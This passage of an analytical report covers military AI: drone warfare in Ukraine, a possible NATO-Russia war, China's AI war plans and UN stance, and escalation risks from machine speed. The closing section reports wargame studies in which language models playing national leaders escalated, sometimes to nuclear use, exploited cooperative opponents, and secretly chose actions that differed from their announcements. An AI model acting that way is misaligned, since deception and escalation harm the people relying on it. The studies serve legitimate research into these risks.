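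The cheap improvisations had drawbacks. In early 2025, a doctored version of the map app was sending soldiers' locations to whoever had planted spyware in it. Russian military scholars judged that year that their forces were 1.5 to 2 years behind Delta, Ukraine's shared digital map of the battlefield.

The tempo of fighting has risen along with the speed of decisions. A senior Russian officer said that drones carry out up to 80 percent of fire missions and that Russian forces strike about 300 targets a day. AI may contribute more later, since Russia has begun storing drone video and strike results to train recognition software.

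### Copying in weeks, inventing in years

According to CSIS's study of Ukraine, each side can copy the other's drone hardware "in a matter of weeks", so Ukrainian firms encrypt their software. One Ukrainian company needs several weeks to a month to fit its targeting kit to a new type of drone. Soldiers can learn to use such a kit in a day or less. Russia removed the modem from its V2U drone within about four months of the date Ukraine first recovered a V2U.

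Each fix also leads to a new countermeasure. When interceptors began stopping most Shaheds, Russia started fitting the drones with jammers and building more jet-powered ones, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is now losing 95% of its Shaheds to Ukrainian interception*. Ukraine responded with faster interceptors such as the STING S, which was moving towards mass production by September 2026.

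Bigger changes took much longer than monthly software updates. Ukrainian developers began working on AI guidance in mid-2023, according to Trench Art (2026), but it reached FPV drones in large numbers only in 2025. An armed force that prepared only for monthly updates would miss the slower work that made those updates useful.

Russia is often slower to invent than Ukraine but good at expanding what works. Its defence ministry set up the Rubicon centre in August 2024 by absorbing experienced volunteer units, whose operators fought and also taught other units to hunt Ukrainian drone crews, antennas and satellite terminals. Sanctions have not cut off Russia's supply of foreign drone parts. Of 705 components useful for AI that investigators found in Russian drones, more than half came from American companies.

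### Why the front has moved so slowly

The war in Ukraine suggests that finding and hitting targets faster is not enough to win a land war quickly. Russian troops took Avdiivka in February 2024 and were still fighting for Pokrovsk, about 45 kilometres away, at the end of 2025, an average advance of less than 70 metres a day.

One reason is that a short kill chain hurts the side that has to move. Suppose an attacking column must cross 10 kilometres of open ground at 30 kilometres an hour, which takes 20 minutes. A defender who needs two hours to organise a strike will be too late, but one who needs five minutes can strike four times during the crossing. Faster strikes help the attacker less, because the defenders are mostly in cellars and trenches and need not show themselves.

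Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, gives a broader reason in his book *Military Power* (2004) and a 2023 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. He argues that firepower has been deadly enough since the First World War to destroy any force that moves in the open. Armies survive by spreading out, using cover and firing to keep the enemy's heads down while they advance. How well each side does this matters more than whose weapons are newer. An attacker can break through a thin defence, but a deep one with trenches, minefields and reserves will usually hold.

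The early years of the war fit this well. In September 2022 Ukraine broke through a thinly held line near Kharkiv and retook a large area within days. In summer 2023 it attacked deep Russian defences in the south with more Western equipment than before, but gained little.

The other camp thinks drones have since changed the nature of the fighting. Drones now cause about 80 percent of casualties in Ukraine, according to ChinaTalk's *Ukraine's Drone War*, and Biddle's essay appeared before that was true. Kasapoglu's *Ukraine's Drone War*, a separate work, describes a battle at "machine speed" in which constant surveillance and precise weapons have changed both manoeuvre and attrition. Zagorodnyuk's *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026) says Ukraine is changing military doctrine. The camp's strongest point is that a drone costing a few thousand dollars may now find a supply truck 100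 kilometres behind the line, where it would have been fairly safe in earlier wars.

One can still argue that drones have changed war less than they seem to, because soldiers have adapted in familiar ways, by moving in twos and threes, waiting for fog and hanging nets over roads. In August 2024, Ukraine also made a surprise attack on a weakly defended part of Russia's Kursk region and advanced quickly, although both sides already had plenty of drones. *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?* (Salinas and LeVay, 2026) suggests that drones may look dominant partly because the armies below them manoeuvre badly. *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield* (Fried, 2025) accepts that drones have revolutionised tactics but doubts that they will stay dominant as countermeasures improve.

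Biddle's argument better explains which territory each side holds, while the case for transformation better explains how soldiers die and why supplies fail to arrive. Neither gives much support to the idea that the side that decides faster wins. Both armies can now hit much of what they see near the front within minutes, and the result so far has been a near-stalemate with heavy losses. A large lead in speed might have had a different effect, but neither side has kept one for long.

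### What would differ in a war with NATO

Air power is the largest difference between the war in Ukraine and a war between NATO and Russia. Neither side has controlled the sky over Ukraine, so drones and artillery hit many of the targets that bombers might otherwise hit. NATO would try to destroy Russia's air defences and then attack its guns, depots, bridges and headquarters from the air. If that worked within days, Russian troops might be unable to hold a deep defence, and the front could move much faster than it has in Ukraine. If it took months, NATO's soldiers would have to fight in conditions like those in Ukraine, with far less experience of them.

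Short distances would make the opening of a war in the Baltic states more dangerous. Ukraine could give up ground in 2022 and recover, but the Baltic states have little to give up. Tallinn, Estonia's capital, is about 200 kilometres from the Russian border at Narva, so a drone with the Hornet's range could threaten it from inside Russia. Narva is even closer to St Petersburg than to Tallinn.

Missile stocks would limit both sides. In October 2025, Russia launched about 170 Shahed-type drones a day. At that rate, an alliance that fired one missile at each drone would use more than 5,000 missiles a month. NATO would need cheap interceptors like Ukraine's, and the crews and radars to use them. These interceptors would not help against ballistic missiles. Ukraine stopped only about 30 percent of those in November 2025, according to the Konrad Adenauer Foundation.

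In a war with Russia, NATO would probably also need drones that can work without a link to their operators. Chatham House (2021) found that Russian strategists gave high priority to disrupting an enemy's command and communications, and Russian jamming units have had years of practice since. NATO could meet much of this need as Ukraine has, with drones that guide themselves to targets a person has chosen.

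As on Taiwan, a first strike would gain little against hidden stocks of small drones, but it could gain more against aircraft parked in the open. On June 1, 2025, Ukraine launched 117 drones from trucks it had smuggled close to Russian air bases, and damaged or destroyed a number of bombers. Either side could try the same in the first hour of a larger war, which is a reason to build shelters for aircraft.

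Nuclear weapons would affect every decision. Russia has used nuclear threats throughout the war to discourage Western help for Ukraine. Its revised doctrine of November 2024 allows a nuclear response to a conventional attack that critically threatens the sovereignty or territory of Russia or Belarus. Russia did not use nuclear weapons after Ukraine attacked its bombers, so it does not always act on its threats. But Ukraine could not have gone on to attack the rest of Russia's nuclear forces, and NATO could. A fast NATO air campaign against radars, missile launchers and headquarters inside Russia might be good tactics, but Russia's leaders might also see it as the start of an attempt to disarm their country.

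## China's plans for AI-driven war

American officials often justify autonomous weapons by pointing to what an opponent, usually China, may build. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), expect AI to shape the next era of war and have openly advertised for companies to supply the software. Their ambitions are therefore fairly easy to study, but it is much harder to find out what their units could do with AI in a real war.

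### What "intelligentized warfare" means

Chinese military writers divide modern war into three stages. In mechanized warfare, the side with better ships, tanks and aircraft had the advantage. In "informatized" warfare, networks connected those weapons to sensors and headquarters. CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* traces the idea of mechanized warfare to the Second World War and that of informatized warfare to the American campaign against Iraq in 1991. "Intelligentized" warfare adds AI, which would interpret data, propose or make decisions, and control uncrewed weapons. Xi Jinping, China's leader, told the PLA in October 2017 to speed up the third stage. The stages overlap, and in 2020 the defence ministry described the PLA as having "basically achieved" only the first.

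"Intelligent warfare" has no agreed definition. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021) surveyed 52 Chinese articles published between October 2017 and December 2020 and found that most did not define the term. One article described it as using AI to "enhance, extend, and replace human intelligence". *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida, 2022) puts more emphasis on officers and machines making decisions together than on machines replacing people.

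More than two-thirds of the surveyed articles came from the *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, where officers argue about ideas that may never become policy. The articles vary in quality, and one writer repeats a story that American forces used a brain-control weapon to make Iraqi insurgents surrender in 2007. A striking claim by one Chinese officer is therefore weak evidence of what China will do.

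### Attacking the whole system

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) reports that the Pentagon believes "system destruction warfare" is probably China's main theory of how to fight. Under this theory, the People's Liberation Army (PLA) would attack whatever lets an enemy's forces fight as a whole, such as their sensors, command posts, communications and supply lines. An American squadron could do little without fuel, orders or knowledge of where the enemy is, even if all its aircraft survived. A related concept, multi-domain precision warfare, uses AI to help find the weak points in these systems.

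The speed of an attack matters because the defender repairs damage while the attack continues. Suppose an American force relies on 12 radar and communications sites and needs two hours to restore or replace each one. If China disables two sites an hour, about four are out of action at any time, and the force can probably work around the gaps. If China disables six an hour, all 12 are out after two hours and stay out. But if the Americans cut the repair time to 40 minutes, only about four are out at once, even at the faster rate.

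The attacker in this example needs a high tempo more than quick individual decisions, except against moving targets such as a radar plane. It also needs many missiles, since attacking six sites an hour with two missiles each would use 288 in a day. Spare sites and quick repairs are therefore a good defence, as is a flexible "kill web" like the one the Mitchell Institute recommends.

Drone swarms are one proposed way to raise the tempo. In a *PLA Daily* article on uncrewed forces, Du, Zhang and Zhang (2026) call for cheap, expendable drones to attack from several directions at once and break the opponent's OODA loop. Their main target is the enemy's ability to understand events and make decisions.

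### Will combat become too fast for people?

Some Chinese authors go further and expect fighting to become too fast for people to direct. In 2017 Elsa Kania, an American researcher, popularised this idea in Washington as the "battlefield singularity", a phrase from Chinese military writing. One article in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's survey cites AlphaGo, the Google program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, and predicts that AI will take people "out of the loop". Others expect decision times to shrink from seconds to milliseconds or even nanoseconds. A nanosecond is too short for an order to reach another ship, because light travels only 30 centimetres in that time.

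Sheng, Liang and Song (2026) give a more careful recent version in a *PLA Daily* article of November 12. They describe a move from people "in the loop", who approve each step, to people "on the loop", who supervise and can intervene. People may eventually leave the loop altogether. Commanders would write rules in advance, and huge numbers of "micro decision centres" would act on them without waiting for orders. Aegis crews already do something similar, for a much narrower task, when they enter firing rules for the automatic mode.

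Pollpeter and Kerrigan found that only a minority of writers expected machines to replace people completely. Most wanted people to remain in command, especially of strategy, while giving machines more freedom in battle. Cooperation between people and machines was a theme in 34 of the 52 articles, and many writers cited the Maoist teaching that people decide the outcome of wars. The camps overlap, because two of the articles cited for the view that machines will replace people are also cited for the view that machines cannot match human ingenuity.

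Sheng and colleagues insist that humans keep final control. They want human checkpoints in the decision process and an automatic handover to a person whenever the software has low confidence in its answer. That handover would be hard to carry out in the situation they describe, where thousands of machines act faster than anyone can follow. It also wouldn't be triggered if the software were confident but wrong.

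### Chinese doubts

Chinese specialists worry about many of the same problems as American ones. Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* and studied the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. PLA officers or researchers wrote 20 of these, and most of the rest came from defence companies and universities.

The authors often worried about losing control of software that nobody could explain or predict, which might hit friendly forces, kill civilians or widen a war. Several thought that enemies could mislead image recognition with altered inputs or corrupt the data used to train it. Some doubted that sensors could tell warships from civilian ships in crowded waters, a problem that American drones would also face in the Taiwan Strait.

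Data was another weakness. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so it has little combat data to train weapons on. Exercises are a poor substitute because they are smaller and less intense. Writers at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the PLA still kept some records on paper. Others criticised the PLA's standards and testing methods. Most of the experts believed the United States was ahead.

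Some of their complaints are out of date. The articles describe AI as good only for narrow tasks, but they predate the large language models that can now reason through long problems and read untidy records. Better models do not provide combat experience, though, and Chinese writers still worry about testing. In June 2026 Du and colleagues acknowledged difficulty in turning what is technically feasible into what works tactically. They called for trials under heavy jamming and cyberattack, and for judging a system by whether it succeeds against an opponent, not just by whether its functions work.

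Authors may exaggerate a shortage to win money for their own field, or understate it because criticising the PLA too openly would put their careers at risk. Both biases are hard to measure. The repeated complaints about data and testing are more convincing than the comparisons with the United States, because the authors know their own institutions better than American ones.

The PLA also has a problem with weak officers, and uses the phrase "five incapables" for commanders who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Probasco and colleagues conclude that the PLA sees decision-support systems partly as a way to compensate for these weaknesses. None of the 52 articles in the earlier survey proposed using AI for this purpose, so the idea may be newer, or more common in private than in the military press.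 Using AI this way is also risky, because an inexperienced officer is less likely to notice when the software is wrong.

### Would the Party trust a machine more than an officer?

The Communist Party's control over the armed forces could slow decisions more than a shortage of software. A Party committee in each unit oversees major decisions, and the commander shares responsibility with a political commissar. The *PLA Daily* has run at least four articles since July 30, 2026, on giving frontline commanders more freedom, according to DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026). In one, Shi Jiading and Zhao Lin complain that troops in recent wars lost opportunities because they had to ask permission "level by level". In another, two Air Force researchers praise Delta, Ukraine's shared digital map, because a unit with advance authority can strike targets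 in its own area without asking again.

Shi and Zhao propose that a unit's authority should widen automatically under sudden threat and narrow again afterwards, partly so that the unit can fight on if its headquarters is destroyed. They would still keep larger operations under central command. This reform would speed up decisions without requiring autonomous weapons.

Tight political control may well lead China to delegate more to machines, because a program has no political ambitions and cannot defect. Foreign Affairs' *China's AI Arsenal* (2026) reports that Chinese leaders do not trust the PLA's chain of command, and Nouwens's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* discusses AI-enabled command as a way around possible disloyalty. The Party showed how deep its distrust goes in October 2025, when it expelled nine senior officers, including a vice-chairman of the commission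 that runs the armed forces.

On the other hand, leaders who dislike delegating to officers may also dislike delegating to software they cannot explain. Bresnick, in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, warns that centralized decision-making may prevent the PLA from making good use of decision-support systems. Producing a recommendation in ten seconds saves little time if it still needs approval at several levels. AI can also embarrass the Party, as Sacks (2023) shows in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*. In 2017, Chinese chatbots meant to spread the Party's message instead called it "corrupt and incompetent".

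How willingly China's leaders adopt military AI may depend on the task. Software that gives Beijing a clearer view of every unit strengthens central control, so they have good reason to adopt it. They could also favor weapons that follow rules written in Beijing, because they would not have to trust a distant colonel's judgment. But a mistake in those rules would affect every weapon using them at once. Leaders are least likely to delegate to AI the decision to start a war or make a major strike, and there is no evidence that they plan to.

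### What China has built, tested and shown

The most detailed evidence of what the PLA wants comes from its advertisements for suppliers. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. Most of the targeting requests were for finding targets, fixing their positions and tracking them. The PLA also sought software to detect submarines, follow satellites, predict social unrest abroad and produce deepfakes. In one request, it sought a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles (320 kilometres).

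The 9,000 requests include some for virtual-reality equipment, data collection and manufacturing tools, and none was for a major weapon. Many were for small sums, and the deadlines were often three to six months, which suggests that they were for experiments. A request does not show that anybody delivered a working product. Other researchers cannot easily check the collection, because the documents are no longer online. Still, the short deadlines indicate that China is trying to adapt faster, as Hegseth is trying to make the United States do.

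China showed uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater drones and combat jets at its September 2025 parade. In March 2026 state television showed a complete operation by the Atlas drone swarm, which uses a launch vehicle, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) quotes the state electronics company CETC as saying that swarms are moving from small demonstrations to large-scale use. CETC has an interest in saying so, but it also warns that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive without being effective in combat.

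The table separates these systems by the strength of the evidence.

| System | Public evidence | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic guns on warships, similar to Phalanx | Many years of service | Fielded |
| Harpy, an Israeli drone that searches for radars and dives on them | Chinese purchase in the 1990s | Fielded |
| Undersea surveillance sensors | American analysts' account of existing deployments | Fielded |
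| Small army attack drones | Official video of a strike on an uncrewed boat, August 2026 | In use by army units, degree of autonomy unknown |
| Atlas swarm | Television demonstration, March 2026 | Demonstrated |
| Planning software based on a language model | University researchers' results, 2025 | Tested in simulation |
| Uncrewed submarines and ground vehicles | Parade, September 2025 | Displayed |
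| Control system for more than 80 aircraft | Request to suppliers, 2023–24 | Requested |

China Military Online's *When Drones Swoop* (2026) shows drones attacking a boat, but its caption does not explain how they chose their target. The Japanese edition of *People's Daily* (2026) describes drones as a new source of target information for the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles. If that is true, this use of drones could matter more than swarms, because long-range missiles are of little use against ships that China cannot find.

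Language models are entering military planning as well. Yuan (2026) describes Chinese writers who value generative AI as a source of information for commanders. In October 2025 Reuters reported on a system at Xi'an Technological University, built on the Chinese model DeepSeek, that assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. Its developers said human planners would need 48 hours. At that rate the planners would spend about 17 seconds on each scenario, which is too little for careful staff work. As in the American DASH experiments, the number of plans matters less than whether they would work against an enemy.

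The public record does not show China fielding large numbers of AI weapons that choose their own targets. Its best-documented autonomous weapons, ship defences and the Harpy, are based on decades-old concepts. Secret programmes may be further ahead.

### What China would give up at the United Nations

China has supported a ban on autonomous weapons while developing them. It called for a binding UN protocol in 2016, as Sacks notes, and published a national AI development plan the next year. At UN talks in 2018 it backed a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them.

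China's position paper that year listed five basic features of the weapons it had in mind:

- they are lethal;
- no person intervenes at any point in the task;
- nobody can stop them once they start;
- they kill regardless of conditions or targets;
- they learn by themselves and expand their abilities beyond what people expect.

China's ban would apparently cover only weapons with all five characteristics, and almost no useful weapon has them all. The Harpy chooses its own target, so it is autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. But it attacks only radars and does not learn in flight, so China's ban would not cover it. Nor would the ban cover Russia's V2U, even a version without a modem, if its software looks only for certain types of vehicle. A manufacturer could exempt almost any other weapon by adding a way to stop it.

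In 2022 China proposed a similar division between "unacceptable" weapons and "acceptable" ones that people can suspend at any time. Banning the first group would have some value, because a weapon that nobody can stop would also endanger its owner. But China would give up little or nothing that it is known to have or want. The United States gives up little more under its own position, because weapons that meet the Pentagon's broader definition go through a review process but are not banned.

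### How each country uses the other

The Strategy Bridge's *China's Quest for an AI Revolution in Warfare* (2017) finds that close study of American programmes influenced the PLA's first ideas about AI. These programmes included the Third Offset, a Pentagon effort to regain a technological lead. Sheng and colleagues now list competition among the major powers as one of three forces driving the PLA to adopt AI. They also call for international limits, because highly autonomous attack weapons could make wars easier to start.

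Americans make much the same argument. In 2021 a US national commission on AI warned that China could become the world leader in AI within a decade. CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023) calls China's success uncertain, but recommends that the United States slow China's military AI and build its own to stay ahead. It also recommends negotiations. On a Lawfare podcast about his study, Bresnick said, "We worry that China is catching up to us." Most of the Chinese experts in the study thought China was behind.

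Both sides tend to assume that the weapons the other announces already exist. A Chinese officer who took the Replicator announcement at face value would have greatly overestimated the number of American drones. Americans can make the same mistake when they see a Chinese parade or read a list of 9,000 requests. Foreign Affairs acknowledges that Chinese state media may oversell new systems, but it also finds Chinese requests that closely resemble Replicator and the Pentagon's efforts to connect its forces.

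China can build far more drones than the United States, and it is studying Ukraine's drone war more systematically than any other outside power, according to The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war's latest drone tactics?* (2026). This is a stronger argument for American spending on defences against drones than for letting weapons fire without human approval. If China's main advantage is in manufacturing, American weapons that fire ten seconds sooner will not offset it.

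### Choosing the opening moment

In a war over Taiwan, China could choose when to start, which reduces its need for quick decisions at the beginning. Suppose its planners want to hit 500 fixed targets, and each takes one officer two hours to prepare. Twenty officers could finish in 50 working hours. With months to prepare, they could check every target again without making their missiles less effective.

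That advantage fades once fighting starts, because surviving ships and launchers may move before an officer can prepare an attack. China would also want to win before American reinforcements arrived. Sacks writes that China prefers to seize the initiative and present opponents with a "fait accompli", a result they cannot easily reverse. Machine speed would therefore help China most after its first salvo, when it would have to find moving targets and keep the American network from recovering.

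Surprise also has limits, because an invasion fleet would take weeks to assemble and American satellites would probably notice. If the United States then spread out its aircraft and moved its ships, many of the targets China had prepared to strike would be empty, and China would need faster targeting earlier in the war. China could hide preparations for a missile attack more easily, perhaps behind an exercise, but missiles alone would not put troops on Taiwan.

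The larger danger is that Chinese leaders might believe AI could make a first strike decisive. Some writers in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's survey think AI favours the side that attacks first, and one calls the ability to strike first the "eternal winning mechanism" of war. Another suggests placing autonomous weapons near their targets in advance and activating them for a surprise attack. But most of the scholars in Bresnick's study feared that AI and other new technologies could damage strategic stability, in part by encouraging pre-emptive strikes. The United States could strengthen the case against striking first by making its forces harder to paralyse, with more shelters, backup communications and scattered bases.

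## Could machine speed start or widen a war?

A government that would prefer peace may still attack if it thinks its opponent is about to. Machine speed could increase this risk by making it more dangerous to wait, or by letting weapons fire before anyone has checked whether an alarm is real. It could also widen a war that has already begun, if automated forces return fire faster than leaders can agree to stop.

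### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The classic account of this danger is in *The Strategy of Conflict*, by the American economist Thomas Schelling (1980). Schelling describes a householder who takes a gun downstairs after hearing a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But each may suspect that the other is about to shoot, and that the other suspects the same of him. Either could then fire in self-defence at someone who only wanted to stay alive.

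A simple version of Schelling's calculation shows how much suspicion it takes to make an attack worthwhile. Suppose that striking first would cost a country 40, on some scale that combines lives, ships and money. Being struck first would cost 100, and peace would cost nothing. Let *p* be the probability that the opponent will attack. If the country strikes, it pays 40. If it waits, it pays 100 with probability *p* and otherwise nothing, which averages out at 100*p*. Striking is therefore cheaper when

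100*p* > 40, or *p* > 40%.

The threshold is simply the cost of striking first divided by the cost of being struck first.

| Change | Cost of striking first | Cost of being struck first | Strike if attack is more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| Better strike weapons | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Better defence | 40 | 50 | 80% |
| Both | 20 | 50 | 40% |

Better strike weapons make a country readier to attack, and better defences make it readier to wait. If it gets both, the two effects cancel out, much as better attack and better defence did in the salvo model. Its opponent may still be worse off. If the new strike weapons raise the opponent's loss from being struck first from 100 to 160, the opponent's threshold falls from 40 to 25 percent, even though it has bought nothing itself.

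The calculation assumes that striking first brings a loss of 40 even if the opponent was about to attack. If two attacks that crossed in mid-air would bring a loss of 70, the threshold would rise to 57 percent. The calculation also assumes that peace brings no loss. If China's leaders thought that waiting meant losing Taiwan for good, and put that loss at 20, their threshold would fall to 25 percent. Finally, real governments are made up of many people and have more than two options. They can move their aircraft, telephone their opponent or wait another day for better information, and they seldom know any of the numbers in the calculation.

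### When fear feeds on itself

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) found it surprisingly difficult to build a model in which two rational players' fears increase each other until one attacks. The fear either has no effect or leads straight to war. Suppose each country is known to have a 20 percent chance of attacking by mistake or out of irrationality, and each would strike first if it thought the other's chance of attacking was above 40 percent. Neither has enough reason to strike, and both can see this, so neither has any further reason to fear an attack. If one country's chance of attacking were 45 percent, the other would strike, and the first, foreseeing this, would strike too.

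Schelling did get the spiral when he added imperfect alarms. A warning system can mistake a seagull for an attacking aircraft, or an aircraft for a seagull. Without a better system, a commander can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. When an attack seems more likely, a rational commander makes the alarm more sensitive, but this raises the chance of attacking because of a seagull. The opponent then has more to fear, so it makes its own alarm more sensitive.

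Suppose each side starts with a 10 percent chance of attacking and adds half of the chance it sees that the other will attack. Both settle at 20 percent, since 10 plus half of 20 is 20. If each side reacts more strongly and adds four-fifths instead, both settle at 50 percent, even though they still start at 10. That is above the 40 percent threshold, so they attack.

An automatic weapon fires when its sensors detect an attack, without waiting for a person to decide. A crew that loosens the firing rules of an automatic mode during a crisis makes the same trade as Schelling's commander. Loosening the rules is fairly safe when the weapon can hit only incoming missiles, but much less safe when it can attack the ship or base suspected of launching them.

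### Swarms that watch each other

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, apply this worry to swarms of autonomous drones. In a severe crisis, two hostile swarms might wait close together, each programmed to evade or counterattack within a fraction of a second. Sunlight glinting off metal that looks like a rocket's flame, a sudden turn that the other swarm misreads, or a simple malfunction could set off these reactions. Neither side could test how the two programs would behave together, because neither would share its software with the enemy.

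More swarms would mean more chances for a mistake. If each swarm had a one-in-a-thousand chance per day of firing at something harmless (an invented rate), and the mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one in a 30-day crisis would be about 6 percent with one swarm on each side and about 45 percent with ten. If people checked each alarm and caught nine mistakes in ten, the chance with ten swarms on each side would fall to about 6 percent.

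Altmann and Sauer also expect swarms to tempt governments into deliberate attacks. The drones would be cheap and put no pilots at risk, and they could overwhelm a defence from several directions at once. Even the little explosive a small drone could carry might be enough to destroy an antenna or kill a leader. Johnson, in *Artificial intelligence, drone swarming and escalation risks in future warfare*, warns of "use-them-or-lose-them" situations, in which a force must attack or risk losing its weapons. That description would roughly fit a swarm waiting near an enemy fleet with half an hour of battery left, but not drones stored in a garage on Taiwan.

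These arguments mostly concern cases where both sides have autonomous forces near each other. Altmann and Sauer accept that the automatic spiral would not occur against an opponent without such weapons. It would also stop if people on one side still decided how to respond. A terrible mistake made at machine speed is less likely to start a war if people have time to decide on the response. After USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran had that time and did not go to war with the United States.

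### The flash-crash comparison

The usual civilian example of a machine spiral is the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. A large automated sale had set off rapid trading between other programs, which bought from and resold to one another while ordinary buyers withdrew. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, and buyers began to return. Exchanges later cancelled many of the trades made at the most absurd prices.

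Altmann and Sauer also describe a less harmful case from 2011. Two booksellers' pricing programs kept reacting to each other on Amazon until an out-of-print biology textbook was listed at $23.7 million. Nobody had bought it by the time one of the sellers noticed. In both cases, each program followed its own rules, and the problem came from how the programs interacted.

Comparing war to automated trading exaggerates how fast a war could go. Trading programs can exchange thousands of orders in a second because an order is only data. A drone flying at 50 metres a second needs 20 seconds to reach another swarm a kilometre away. Missiles flying at five times the speed of sound would take about five minutes to travel between fleets 500 kilometres apart, and slower ones would take about half an hour. Ships also run out of missiles, whereas a trading program can keep placing orders until someone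 stops it. A "flash war" lasting seconds is more plausible in cyberattacks or jamming, where signals travel at nearly the speed of light.

But slow weapons help little if nobody can call them back. A crew can launch a missile by mistake in an instant, and may then spend five minutes watching it approach its target. An exchange can cancel a trade or pause trading for everyone, but nobody can undo a missile strike or make both sides in a war pause at once. A side that paused alone would worry that the other was using the time to attack. The flash crash is therefore good evidence that programs can combine in ways their owners did not intend, but poor evidence about how fast a war would spread or how easily it would stop.

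### Fear of losing too quickly

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, worries more about what leaders expect than about malfunctioning swarms. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, which describes a talk on the same subject as his 2019 article, traces the danger to two features of autonomous weapons: faster operations and less human control over decisions in battle. A country will expect smaller losses from attacking if it thinks its forces could win faster, and larger losses from waiting if it thinks they could lose faster. In the earlier example, if the losses were 30 for striking first and 120 for being struck first, the threshold would fall from 40 to 25 percent.

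Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, restates the argument that leaders may fear losing a conventional war before they have had time to think, and so prepare to act on less information or hand authority to subordinates in advance. They would be reacting to how fast they believe the war will go rather than its actual speed, so exaggerated announcements about new drones become more dangerous.

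Horowitz expects this problem to be worst soon after armed forces adopt a technology, when people expect more of it than it can do. Accidents may then make them trust it too little, but experience should eventually make their expectations more accurate. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people with little knowledge or experience of AI were the most likely to be overconfident about it. Even a new surveillance program that worked fairly well could therefore make a crisis more dangerous, if it convinced an inexperienced leader that it had found nearly all the enemy's launchers.

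The same article also gives reasons to doubt the argument. Armed forces already plan for quick conventional defeats, and leaders usually try to avoid limiting their own options. The war in Ukraine is further reason to doubt that machine speed brings quick victories on land, since both armies strike fast and yet the front barely moves. However, the losses of aircraft on the ground at air bases in the CSIS Taiwan games would make it reasonable to fear losing an air force in the first days of a war.

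### RAND's game

No two countries have yet faced each other with large autonomous forces on both sides in a crisis short of war, so researchers have used wargames. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, drew lessons from a wargame about a conventional conflict. Human players commanded crewed and uncrewed forces and could choose how much autonomy to give their systems.

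The players changed the level of autonomy to show resolve and commitment, much as a government might send an aircraft carrier. The speed of the autonomous systems then led to escalation the players had not intended. Crewed forces also seemed better at deterring an opponent, perhaps because putting people in danger is a more convincing commitment. But replacing them with uncrewed forces did not necessarily make allies feel abandoned.

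Schelling described this kind of signalling long before, in *The Strategy of Conflict*. He compares brinkmanship to walking down a steepening slope while roped to an opponent. The threat comes from the growing risk that both will slip, rather than from a declared intention to jump off a cliff. He also imagines a box with a roulette wheel inside that might set off a war on any day until the opponent gives way. A commander who switches a fleet to automatic fire creates a similar risk, because no one fully controls what happens next.

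An automatic setting is seriously flawed as a threat, though, because the opponent cannot see it and might take an announcement for a bluff. Schelling's box works only if the opponent knows it is running and understands the odds. If the opponent doesn't believe the setting is on, the side that changed it would bear the full risk of an accident and get little deterrence. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially attempts to calm the situation.

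RAND calls the work exploratory, and one game cannot show how likely escalation is. The players knew that nobody would die, and they may have experimented with settings that a real admiral would leave alone. It is also hard to know how much of the escalation came from speed, because there was no matching game in which the same players had no autonomous systems. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a more controlled experiment from early 2023, in which researchers varied what experienced players knew about a rival's AI, but it tested the effect of uncertainty about AI, not of machine speed. RAND's game is best read as a demonstration that unintended escalation can happen and a warning that commanders may loosen controls on purpose.

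### Language models as national leaders

Newer studies replace the human players with language models. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues reported that most of the models they tried escalated in games between invented countries, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear use. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues compared players simulated by language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive. These early results are now mostly of historical interest because the models were far weaker than today's.

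In 2025 Payne and Alloui-Cros had models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. Over nearly 32,000 decisions, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this badly hurt their results. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested models in simulated nuclear crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, for a total of 329 turns. On each turn both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement.

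No model gave in or withdrew, although some reduced the violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. Deadlines also changed behaviour a great deal. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline but 75 percent of those with one, partly because it would then use nuclear weapons to avoid defeat. This finding is the closest to Horowitz's fear, because a player that faced imminent defeat took larger risks. But the deadlines were measured in turns of a story, so they did not test what happens when a decision has to be made in seconds.

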